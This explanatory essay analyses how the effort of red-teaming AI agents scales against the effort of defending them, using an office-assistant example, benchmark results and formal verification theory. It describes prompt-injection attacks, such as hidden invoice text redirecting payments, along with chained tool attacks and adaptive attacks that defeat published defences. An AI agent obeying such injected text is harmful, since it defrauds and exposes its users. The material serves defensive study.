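# Does red-teaming an AI agent get harder faster than defending it as its environment grows more complex?

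## What is being compared

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading email, running code or sending money. Red teaming is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures before others do. When developers give an agent more tools, more stored data and longer tasks, its red team has more to search and its defenders have more to protect. Which workload grows faster is an open question, partly because people who argue about it often have different quantities in mind.

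Companies already sell agents of this kind. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the user connects. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said of personal assistants, "They access your email, order stuff and pay your bills." Kovetz would love the help but does not trust any commercial agent with email accounts or banking details.

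### The office assistant

The running example is an office assistant that reads email and web pages, keeps notes, sends messages and pays invoices. Its user asks it to deal with this week's supplier invoices. The model calls the email tool and gets back a list of messages. It opens an invoice, looks up the supplier's web page, checks a note listing the suppliers the user has approved, and calls the payment tool. Each call and its result form one step, and the sequence of steps is a trajectory. The notes remain after the run ends. They are state variables, which are anything stored that changes what the agent does or is allowed to do next, including the mailbox login and the spending limit.

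The assistant is vulnerable because of how language models take in text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the user's request and the content of every email and page end up in a single sequence of tokens, and that the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an invoice might carry a line of white text stating that the supplier has changed banks and that this week's payment should go to a new account. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. Placing content somewhere the agent will look is enough (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026).

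Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and the model only has to refuse a harmful request. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing and hardening agents, stresses that an injection arrives mixed with data the agent must read to finish a legitimate task. The assistant has to ignore the line about the new account and still take the amount due from the same email. Deleting every email from outside would stop the attack, but the assistant could no longer do tasks that depend on those emails.

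An entry point is any place where outside content reaches the model. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, lists email messages, group chats, local files, web pages, responses from other software, items in code repositories and executable programs. An attack path is a route from an entry point through one or more steps to a harmful action. One path for the office assistant runs straight from an email to a payment. Another runs from a web page into a note and, a week later, from the note into a message to a client. The attack surface is all the places where an outsider can influence the agent, together with the harmful actions reachable from them.

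### How testers score an attack

An evaluator checks the finished trajectory to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted and whether it completed the user's task. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes, with or without a defence. An attack and the user's task can both succeed in the same run, as when the assistant pays the fraudster and then accurately summarises the other invoices. The public red-teaming competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) required most attacks to leave no clue in the agent's final reply, because that reply is usually all the user sees.

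The same agent can look fairly safe when successful attacks are counted per attempt and too risky to deploy when they are counted per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. About 9% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

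"ASR at k" connects the two figures. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches the goal. You can't safely calculate it from a single averaged ASR, because the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance p of success. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran five attack tasks against a 2024 model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% on a single try and 80% after 25 tries, where the formula would have predicted practically 100%. This is probably because attacks on some tasks worked almost every time and attacks on others hardly ever did, and repetition makes little difference in either case.

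Those 25 tries repeated the same attacks and relied on randomness in the model's output to produce different results. A real attacker would also change the attack. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes a fixed (or static) attack as one chosen independently of the model being defended. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises according to how the target and its defences respond. Fixed attacks can have low success rates even without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would have looked excellent. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack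 success rates near zero.

### What a threat model fixes

These rates mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker controls, what the attacker knows and how often the attacker may retry. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email. They saw the conversation up to that point and knew the exact tool call they had to provoke, but not the full definitions of the tools. They could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. The agent had only one turn to respond, so attackers could not escalate over several exchanges. Outsiders rarely know that much about a stranger's assistant, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not a forecast of real-world attacks. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests and adds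 that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

Assumptions about the attacker's budget matter just as much. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker large computing resources and state that they want to know whether a defence can be broken, regardless of how hard that is. This is standard practice in security and sensible for judging a defence, but their headline result alone is little help in working out how the effort grows as the agent's environment grows. To measure that, a tester has to keep the threat model fixed while adding tools or steps. Otherwise, a higher ASR on the larger agent could be due to the attacker having more retries.

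### Four quantities

Let n be the size of the agent's environment, counted in tools, state variables or steps. A quantity f(n) grows superlinearly if f(n)/n increases without limit as n increases. Roughly, doubling the environment more than doubles the quantity. "Difficulty" can mean at least four quantities, and one can grow superlinearly while another stays flat.

The number of attack paths is the easiest to picture. The office assistant has two entry points open to outsiders (email and web pages) and two actions that can do direct harm (messages and payments), so it has four direct paths. Doubling both the entry points and the actions gives sixteen, not counting any paths that run through the notes. The number of paths grows superlinearly when new entry points and new actions combine like this, and linearly when each new tool adds only its own separate path.

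The effort to find one working attack can be measured in attempts, hours or money spent before the first success. If that effort grows superlinearly, an agent with twice the tools takes more than twice the effort to break. A larger number of paths does not imply superlinear growth. If one path in fifty works, a tester who picks paths at random needs about fifty tries whether the agent has 1,000 paths or 100,000. If newer tools are less secure than the old ones, the effort falls as the agent gains tools.

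Showing that no working attack remains is a different task. A tester who tries every path needs at least 1,000 tries in the smaller case and 100,000 in the larger, and more when an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways, because one try then doesn't settle a path. The effort therefore grows at least as fast as the number of paths, unless some argument rules out many paths at once. A failed search is also weak evidence by itself. *RAISED* ran an adaptive attack tool against its own defended models, and the tool never got a useful signal to improve on. The paper does not report this as a success, because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

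The last quantity is the money, running time and utility given up to defend the agent. It is superlinear if protecting an agent with twenty tools takes more than twice as much as protecting one with ten. *AutoDojo* found that defences which suppressed its fixed attack often reduced utility substantially. Other defences add running time. *Where the check lives* (2026), a blog post, reports that a Peking University scheme that moves permissions outside the model's reach let through 3 of 75 injected attacks, compared with 46 for an ordinary list of forbidden commands, but took 316 seconds on average instead of 145. Neither result shows how fast this quantity grows with n, which the comparison requires.

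Red-teaming can mean finding one failure or showing that none is left. The claim that it gets harder faster than defending could be false for the first task and true for the second.

### Why a success rate cannot be the only yardstick

Most published results are success rates, which are poorly suited to detecting fast growth because they cannot exceed 1. Suppose each attack path has a 2% chance of working, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one works is 64% with 50 paths, 87% with 100, 98% with 200, and above 99.9% with 400. The number of paths has risen eightfold, but the probability has risen by little more than half. Any rising probability eventually flattens like this, however fast the number of paths grows, so a levelling curve of attack success rate (ASR) against number of tools is no evidence that the underlying problem has levelled off.

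In Anthropic's tests, a stronger version of the automated attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking and 40% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 without it. Counted by scenario, the two models had the same result, because the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against each.

Measures without a ceiling work better. In the example above, the expected number of working paths rises from 1 to 8, in proportion to the number of paths. If testers know only the probability P that at least one path works, and the paths are independent, they can use −ln(1 − P), which also grows in proportion to the number of paths. Testers can also measure effort directly. *IterInject* (2026), which refines injections over repeated rounds, reports that the first success came in round 6.2 on average for the model GLM-5.1 and round 1.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These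 averages cover only the cases where the attack eventually succeeded, 86 of 248 for GLM-5.1 and 237 of 248 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they leave out the hardest cases and understate how much harder GLM-5.1 was to attack.

### When one success is enough

An average success rate is a fair guide to minor, reversible harms. If injected text sometimes makes the assistant misfile an email, the total damage is roughly the misfiling rate times the number of emails. The average is a worse guide when a single successful attack can cause a serious loss that can't be undone, such as a payment that the bank cannot recall or a client list sent to a stranger.

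An average ASR can also hide a highly effective attack. Suppose the assistant has ten attack paths, nine of which never work while the tenth works 60% of the time. The average ASR is 6%, but an attacker who has found the tenth path succeeds 60% of the time. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an unknown address to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom, and a single figure of 57% covered all five. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately and warns against dismissing a serious outcome because its success rate is low. Low rates also matter because an attacker can easily send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

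### Two starting positions

One view holds that the attacker has a structural advantage, because the attacker needs only one gap and the defender must close them all. Attacks can be written in ordinary language, so there is no limit to how many are possible. OpenAI describes its browser agent Atlas as facing an "effectively unbounded surface area" of emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and arbitrary web pages. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 target models. On this view, each new tool adds places to attack that the defender must also secure.

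The opposing view is that the defender can change the agent's design, which this picture treats as fixed. Every path that ends in a payment passes through the payment function, so a defender can put a check there, in ordinary program code, that refuses any account not on an approved list. The check works the same way however many paths lead to it. Forcing every action of one kind through a single check that the model cannot skip is called mediation, a principle security engineers have known since the 1970s. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. Its adaptive attacker, trying to extract secrets, eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a filter in application code that inspected each reply before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

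A secret is unusually easy to check for, though, because the program knows in advance what it looks like. A list of approved bank accounts is nearly as easy to check against. But in one of the competition's scenarios, which would suit the office assistant well, the injected text makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read. The user misses the deadline and suffers a real loss. No list of forbidden actions would include marking an email as read, because the assistant properly does this all day. How much mediation helps the defender depends on how many of an agent's harmful actions are like the payment and how many are like marking that email as read.

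## Counting attack paths as tools, state and steps are added

A larger version of the office assistant has ten tools. Four bring in email, web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations, all of which outsiders can write. Three can do direct harm by sending messages, paying invoices or giving other people access to files. The other three read notes, write notes and convert currencies.

### Entry points times harmful actions

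An injection that arrives through any of the four reading tools could trigger any of the three acting tools, so the assistant has 4 × 3 = 12 direct pairs of entry point and harmful action. With eight reading tools and six acting tools, it has 48. In general, *r* entry points and *a* harmful actions make *r* × *a* pairs. If both numbers grow in proportion to the total number of tools, *n*, the number of pairs grows in proportion to *n*².

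If the developer adds only reading tools, the number of pairs grows linearly. The fifth reading tool adds three pairs, one for each acting tool, and so does the twentieth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general claim that an agent's attack surface grows with "the product of the additions rather than their sum". One of its examples is a file reader and an email sender, which are harmless separately but together can send private files to a stranger. The claim is right for additions that combine in this way, but a second currency converter adds no pairs.

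Some attacks need two pieces of outside content. Suppose the payment tool only pays suppliers listed in the assistant's notes. A fraudster then needs one text to get the supplier into the notes and another, the invoice, to ask for the money. With four reading tools there are six pairs of different sources, and with three actions that makes 18 combinations. Doubling both to eight reading tools and six actions gives 28 × 6 = 168, so the count grows roughly with the cube of the number of tools.

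A diagram with arrows from tool to tool cannot show such cases, because an arrow from A to C means that A alone is enough to reach C. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden goal alone, may reach it when they combine their capabilities. The smallest example takes three capabilities. Reviewing tools two at a time can also miss a conflict among three. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes three tools that may each run in two of three network zones. Any two of the tools share a zone, but no zone allows all three.

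### Chains of calls

An attack can also pass through several tools. If the assistant may call any of its n tools at each step, there are n^L possible ordered chains of L calls.

| Calls in the chain | Chains with 10 tools | Chains with 20 tools | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 64,000,000 | 64 times |

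Doubling the number of tools multiplies the number of chains by 2^L, so extra tools add more chains when the agent works on longer tasks. Adding one step multiplies the number of chains by n. The number of chains therefore grows polynomially with the number of tools and exponentially with the number of steps, if the other is held fixed. With ten tools and three steps, there are 1,000 chains. Doubling the tools raises that to 8,000, while doubling the steps raises it to a million.

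### Stored state

The effect of a tool call can depend on what the assistant has stored. In the simplest case, each state variable records a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the assistant is logged in to the bank, whether the user has raised the spending limit, or whether a supplier has approval. Each added variable doubles the number of configurations, so m variables have 2^m. Ten variables give 1,024 configurations and twenty give 1,048,576.

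A fraudulent payment might go through only when the limit is high and the supplier has approval. A tester who tried all 12 direct pairs in each of 1,024 configurations would need 12,288 runs, even with only one wording per attack. Engineers who verify hardware and software call this exponential growth state-space explosion. Software testers often settle for covering every pair or triple of settings.

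Stored notes also lengthen the chains. A false approval that the assistant saves on Monday can affect a payment on Friday, so an attack path can have more steps than a single run.

### Why these counts are upper bounds

Most of these chains are not attacks. An attacker needs the assistant to read outside content and then take a harmful action. If the first call must be to one of the four reading tools and the last to one of the three acting tools, 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 of the 1,000 three-call chains remain. Some of those are pointless, and others are the same attack with an extra step, such as a currency conversion between the email and the payment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, finds that five typical paths cover most observed exploits. This suggests many chains are variants of a few types, although the observed exploits include only what people have thought to try.

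The number of configurations shrinks in the same way. If each of the three acting tools depends on only four of the twenty state variables, a tester who knows which four has 3 × 2^4 = 48 cases to examine instead of 1,048,576.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running an automated tester on 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. The average application had about 50 tools, enough for 125,000 three-call chains. Per application, the tester picked out about 119 plausible risky chains of various lengths and confirmed about 15 flaws that needed several tools and 3 that needed only one. It looked for technical faults, such as running an attacker's commands or altering a database query, so it would not have counted dangers such as a payment to the wrong account. On the other hand, in 62% of the confirmed flaws the malicious text came from the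 user, not from outside content. Even with generous allowances, the number of real attack paths looks far smaller than the number of possible chains.

A small number of chains can still grow quickly, though. When the assistant's tools double, the three-call chains that start with outside content and end in a harmful action go from 120 to 8 × 20 × 6 = 960, the same eightfold increase as before. Discarding a constant share of the chains lowers the total but doesn't change the growth rate. Growth slows only if the share of workable chains falls as the developer adds tools.

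The share does fall if each tool can pass its output to only a few others. If each tool has d possible successors, there are n × d^(L−1) chains, so the number of chains grows linearly with n. With three successors per tool, ten tools make 90 three-call chains and twenty make 180. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each connection between components, which tends to keep d small. In an agent, every tool's output goes into the same sequence of tokens and the model can use it in any later call, so d is close to n unless the developer restricts which tools may follow which.

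If the same share of chains works, finding one failure is no harder after the eightfold increase, but showing that none is left requires ruling out eight times as many chains.

### A metric that adds instead of multiplying

Security researchers measured attack surfaces long before agents of this kind existed. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) counts the methods through which data enters or leaves a system, the channels through which an outsider can connect, and the stored data that outsiders can use to send data in or get it out. It weights each item by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of gaining access to it. For a method, it estimates damage from the privileges the method runs with and effort from the access rights an attacker must first obtain. The score is three sums, one each for methods, channels and data.

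Suppose each of the office assistant's four reading tools has a weight of 1 and each of its three acting tools a weight of 5. The score is then 4 + 15 = 19. With fixed weights the score grows linearly, so doubling the number of each kind of tool raises it to 38, while the number of pairs rises from 12 to 48.

The sum doesn't account for how tools combine. A payment tool adds 5 to an assistant's score even if the assistant reads nothing from outside, so no injection can reach the tool. It adds the same 5 if the assistant has eight reading tools, although it then forms a new pair with each of them.

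Manadhata and Wing do treat attacks as sequences in their underlying theory, where a potential attack is a sequence of actions that includes at least one input or output. They prove that enlarging a system's attack surface keeps all the old potential attacks and adds at least one more. The theorem doesn't give a rate of growth. They also intend a method's weight to reflect how many sequences it can appear in, so an analyst could capture some of the interactions by revising every weight after each new tool is added. But weights based on privileges and access rights stay the same when a new tool appears elsewhere in the system.

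They also acknowledge that, because the weights are added, a system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 scores worse than one with a single entry point of weight 999, although the first is intuitively safer. They therefore compare only similar systems, such as two versions of the same server, where they don't expect such extremes. For these comparisons the metric has some empirical support, since most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs, including Firefox, lowered the score. But an assistant that has just gained the ability to pay invoices may no longer be similar enough to its earlier version for the comparison to be useful. For agents, the sum better indicates how many things a defender must look after than how many routes an attacker has.

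### Harmless calls that do harm together

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, studied attacks that depend on such combinations. Each of its 483 cases uses a chain of two to six tool calls in a simulated environment, such as banking, travel or office work. Every call except the last looks harmless by itself, and the harm comes from the whole sequence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against seven of the eight models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, and 78% of the time against the eighth. An automated judge that scored how each of the attacker's messages looked rated fewer than 2% as harmful, so a filter that reads requests one at a time would have little evidence of an attack.

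These rates do not apply to an outsider who controls one invoice. In STAC the attacker is the user, which makes the attack a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection. STAC also supplied the earlier steps as a ready-made history, so the attacker only had to persuade the agent to make the final call.

Chaining was not always necessary either. On 390 of the cases, a single message asking for the same final goal succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the chained attack. The chained attack could make up to three attempts at the last step, which probably explains part of the difference.

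STAC is good evidence that interactions between tools exist, which is enough to show that approving tools one by one is unsafe. It is not evidence that attack paths grow superlinearly with the number of tools, because Li and colleagues did not vary that number. They also selected chains that they had already confirmed would run, so the 90% success rate does not measure how many dangerous chains an agent has.

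The same limit applies to Wu and colleagues' finding that 302 of their 365 confirmed flaws (83%) needed more than one tool. Averages over 20 differently designed applications do not show how fast the number of attack paths grows. Measuring that growth would require counting the distinct working chains in a single agent as it gains tools.

### Checks grow more slowly than paths

All 12 direct pairs in the ten-tool assistant end at one of three acting tools, so mediation takes three checks. Doubling the tools raises the number of pairs to 48 and the number of checks to six. Those six checks also cover all 960 three-call chains and every longer chain, so adding steps requires no more checks, and neither does adding reading tools.

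This also helps a tester trying to show that no failures remain. If each check needs only the contents of the call, the tester can examine six checks and ignore the routes that lead to them. In the 20 applications that Wu and colleagues tested, each of the 365 flaws ended in one of 199 tools. They recommend placing defences at those tools, such as a fixed list of web addresses that a tool may contact.

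The argument holds only if every harmful action passes through a check that can recognise it. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, describes the harness, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls, as the natural place for enforcement. But a call can start other programs or remote services whose effects the harness can't detect. A tool that runs code is especially hard to check because it counts as one acting tool, yet a program can send messages, delete files and make payments, so one check would have to cover all of these actions.

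Checks can also become more complicated as their number grows. The payment check needs only its list of approved accounts, but a check on outgoing messages may depend on whether the assistant read anything confidential in an earlier step. If the developer had to write a rule for every possible history, the check would need exponentially many rules.

Schneider and colleagues avoid this by keeping a short summary of the history. Each tool has a policy that states, among other things, how sensitive its data may be and whether it sends data outside. A session takes on the strictest settings of the tools and data involved, and the software blocks calls that conflict with them. Their 32 tools form 992 ordered pairs and 4,960 unordered triples. They need only 16 policies because tools with the same security requirements share one, and adding a tool requires at most one more.

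The scheme makes the agent less useful. Its stricter version blocks 71% of ordered tool pairs and 91% of triples, and its looser version blocks 32% and 47%. These are shares of possible combinations, not of tasks users want done, and they depend heavily on how the developer classifies each tool. But adding a tool to a chain can tighten the restrictions and never loosens them, so longer chains are more likely to be blocked. The effort of writing policies can grow linearly while the agent becomes unable to do a growing share of its longer tasks.

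Developers can also reduce the number of paths by splitting an agent up. One assistant with eight reading tools and six acting tools has 48 direct pairs, but two assistants with four reading tools and three acting tools each have 24 in total. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) supports this approach formally by showing that, in its model, removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe. The separation only holds if the two assistants don't share notes. Otherwise, a line that one copies from a web page can reach the one with the payment tool.

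## State-space explosion and what verification can still prove

Testers learn about one run of a system at a time, while engineers using formal verification try to prove a statement about every possible run. A successful proof can rule out every attack path of a certain kind. The most automatic form of verification is model checking, which researchers developed in the early 1980s and engineers use mostly on hardware designs. The engineer writes a simplified model of the system and a condition it must never violate, and a program searches the model for violations.

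### Model checking on a small assistant

Three yes-or-no facts are enough for a small model of the office assistant. *Text* records whether a fraudster's words are in the context, the text the language model is currently working from. *Listed* records whether the fraudster's account is on the approved list in the notes. *Paid* records whether the assistant has sent the fraudster money. A state is one combination of answers, so there are eight states. The assistant starts with all three answers at "no". Four kinds of transition lead from one state to another.

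| Action | When it is possible | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fraudster's email | Always | *Text* becomes yes |
| Add the account to the approved list | *Text* is yes | *Listed* becomes yes |
| Pay the account | *Text* and *listed* are yes | *Paid* becomes yes |
| Clear the context | Always | *Text* becomes no |

The table pessimistically assumes that the language model may obey the fraudster whenever the fraudster's words are in its context. The forbidden states are those where *paid* is yes.

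The program works outwards from the start and keeps a list of the states it has visited. Reading the email leads to a new state in which only *text* is yes. From there, clearing the context leads back to the start, and adding the account leads to a state in which *text* and *listed* are both yes. Paying then leads to a forbidden state, so the program stops and prints the route: read the email, add the account, pay. Engineers call such a route a counterexample, and here it is an attack path.

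Suppose the developer changes the software so that only the user can add accounts, by clicking a button outside the conversation, and the user doesn't add the fraudster's. The second row of the table disappears. When the program searches again, it finds only two states, the start and the one in which only *text* is yes. Every action from either state leads to one of these two, so the search ends. This proves that the assistant in the model never pays the fraudster, however long it runs.

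The red team can therefore use one search procedure both to find a failure and to show that none is left. The search can stop at the first forbidden state in the first case, but must check every reachable state in the second. The program can detect when it has checked them all, whereas a tester whose attacks have all failed can't tell whether there are more to try. The proof covers only the model, however. If the real assistant can also import approved accounts from a spreadsheet, and the engineer left that out of the model, the proof doesn't cover those imports.

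### A short description of an enormous graph

A system with k components that can each be in s states has up to s^k joint states. Suppose the assistant's notes mark each supplier as unknown, awaiting approval or approved. Ten suppliers give 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The number of combinations the assistant can actually reach may be smaller.

Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, identify the size of the table of states as the usual obstacle to checking realistic systems. They wrote that published methods that listed states one by one could handle at most 10^8 states. Computers have much more memory now, but a thousandfold increase makes room for only six more suppliers.

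The difficulty of the search depends on whether it is measured against the size of the graph or the length of its description. If the engineer has the whole graph, with V states and E transitions, a simple search takes time proportional to only V + E. In practice the engineer has a short description, such as the table above, with k yes-or-no variables and some rules, and the graph it describes can have 2^k states. Measured against the length of the description, deciding whether a forbidden state is reachable is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

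A program needs little memory because it doesn't have to store the graph. To check whether a route of at most 2^k steps connects two states, it can try every possible midpoint and repeat the check on each half. After k halvings only single steps remain, so the program holds at most about k midpoints of k bits each at any time. With 20 variables that is roughly 400 bits, but trying all the midpoints takes an enormous amount of time.

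The problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE because any computation with limited memory can be written in the same format. Each bit of memory becomes a variable, each instruction becomes a rule, and the answer "yes" becomes the forbidden state. A fast method for checking every such model would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, and nobody knows of one.

In this worst case, finding out that a route exists is no easier than finding out that none does. The shortest route may be extremely long. For example, twenty variables that count upwards in binary take more than a million steps to reach their last state. The attacks on the office assistant are much shorter, and for short attacks the two tasks differ. Someone who finds a five-step attack can demonstrate it in five steps, but there is no known way to show as briefly, for every system, that no five-step attack exists.

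### Ways to avoid listing every state

PSPACE-completeness concerns the hardest descriptions. Engineers have several ways of handling easier ones, each of which relies on a particular kind of regularity.

Burch and colleagues represent a set of states by a formula and store it as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. Suppose fraud is possible if any approved supplier's bank details have changed. For two suppliers the formula is "(a and b) or (c and d)", where a and c mean that each supplier is approved, and b and d mean that its bank details have changed. The diagram needs four questions. For twenty suppliers it needs only forty, although the formula is true for about 1.1 trillion combinations of answers.

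The program checks a system by starting with a diagram of the initial state, adding every state reachable in one more step, and repeating this until the diagram stops changing. Burch and colleagues used this method to verify models with more than 10^20 states. They point out that systems with many components often have a regular structure, which means a diagram can represent their states more compactly than a plain table can.

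The saving can disappear, however, if the diagram's questions are in an unsuitable order. With twenty suppliers, a diagram that puts all the approval questions before any of the bank-detail questions has to keep track of which suppliers have approval, which takes more than a million branches. Burch and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams don't prevent the explosion in every case.

Partial-order reduction avoids checking every order of actions when the order makes no difference. Ten independent actions can occur in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 different states. If all the orders end in the same place and the condition doesn't depend on the states in between, the program can check a single order with 11 states. Burch and colleagues note that this helps only when the explosion comes from interleaving, so it doesn't help with, for instance, circuits whose parts all change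 at once. It also suits agents less well, because actions that look independent, such as looking up two suppliers, put their results into the same context, and a language model may respond differently if the results arrive in the opposite order. The reduction is valid for the three-fact model of the assistant because order makes no difference in that model.

Abstraction means leaving out details that shouldn't affect the answer. If the software treats all twenty suppliers alike and the question is whether the assistant can pay any one of them without approval, the engineer can track just one supplier, which reduces the 3.5 billion combinations to three.

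A simplified model of this kind must allow everything the real system can do, and it usually allows more, so it may produce false alarms. If the engineer leaves out the spending limit, the program might report a route to a £50,000 payment that the limit would block. The program then tests that route against the full description, finds the missing detail, adds it and searches again. This cycle of abstraction and refinement works well when the answer depends on only a few details, but in the worst case it restores every omitted detail, one at a time.

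Bounded model checking checks only whether a forbidden state is reachable within a fixed number of steps. It turns this question into a large logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. This is often an efficient way to find failures, but it rules out further failures only if the bound is large enough to cover every reachable state. With a bound of two steps, the original assistant would pass, because the shortest route to the fraudulent payment takes three.

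Compositional proof deals with one component at a time. For the office assistant, an engineer might prove that the payment function refuses to pay any account that isn't on the approved list, whatever the rest of the system does, and separately that only a click by the user can change the list. Together, these mean the assistant never pays an account the user hasn't approved. If every component has a short contract of this kind, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. The contracts must state what each component can rely on from the others, since components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Writing such a contract is easy for a payment function with two or three inputs. It is harder for the language model, which accepts any text and can influence every later action.

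### Who can end up with a permission

Two results from 1976 on access control, which determines who may do what to which file, show that a system's rules can matter much more than its size. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each file. The cells hold rights such as "read" or "own". A command checks whether certain rights are present. If they are, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. In one example, Sam creates a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it.

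They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it, and they proved that no algorithm can answer this for every possible set of commands. Because commands can add rows and columns without limit, the table can act as a computer's memory, and someone can design the commands so that the right leaks exactly when the computer's program halts. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt. If the commands can't add rows or columns, the table has a fixed size and the question becomes PSPACE-complete, like reachability in the previous examples.

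Harrison and colleagues stress that an engineer may still be able to prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a whole class of systems. Their own algorithm covers systems in which each command performs a single operation, which they concede are "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations.

*Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, contrasts that theorem with a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder from the same year, for which the answer takes time proportional to the system's size. This system, the take-grant model, represents users, programs and files as points joined by arrows labelled with rights. Someone with a "take" right over another user can take that user's rights, and someone with a "grant" right can pass on their own. Anyone can also create new points or give up rights.

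If every point is a user or program that cooperates, a point can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects it to a point that already has the right. An algorithm can check this just by following the arrows.

The take-grant model also allows unlimited creation, so it has infinitely many possible states. It is still easier to analyse than the finite version of the permission table because its few rules are fixed, whereas Harrison and colleagues let the system's designer write any commands. An agent's developer has a similar choice. If the assistant can share files only through a few fixed rules, the developer may be able to work out everyone who could ever gain access. There may be no general method for this if users and plug-ins can add arbitrary rules for passing permissions on.

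### Attackers who never lose what they have gained

In network security, an intruder who breaks into one computer can often use it to reach the next, and an attack graph maps the possible sequences of break-ins. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and colleagues (2002) used a model checker to generate such graphs. Each point in the graph represented a complete state of the network, so the number of points could grow exponentially with the number of settings.

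In the same year, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, assumed that attackers never lose a privilege once they have gained it, an assumption called monotonicity. A program then needs to keep only one list of privileges. It starts with the attacker's initial privileges, adds any that the attacker could gain through attacks those privileges make possible, and repeats this until the list stops growing. With 20 possible privileges there are 1,048,576 combinations, but the list can grow at most 20 times. If each round checks 50 known attacks, the whole analysis takes about 1,000 checks. MulVAL, a later tool that expresses attacks as logical rules, relies on the same assumption.

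With this method, a red team needs about the same effort to find an attack as to rule all of them out. An attack exists if the forbidden privilege is on the final list; otherwise there is none, at least among the known attacks. Some questions are still hard. *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis* describes a method that runs in polynomial time because it tracks only "good" attack paths instead of all of them, so an analyst who relies on it may make poor choices about which weaknesses to repair first.

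Whether monotonicity holds for the office assistant depends on what the attacker has gained. A false entry in the notes stays until someone deletes it, but text in the context disappears when the developer's software clears it, and a login may expire after an hour. In the original three-fact model, clearing the context doesn't protect the user, because the fraudster's account stays on the list and the next fraudulent email makes the payment possible. More generally, losing a privilege hardly hinders an attacker who can regain it without losing another one that the attack needs.

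Sometimes the loss makes the assistant safe. Suppose the software switches off the payment tool whenever the context contains an outsider's text, and switches it back on only after clearing the context. The fraudster needs the text and the tool at the same time but never has both. A monotonic analysis still lists both, so it reports an attack that can't happen.

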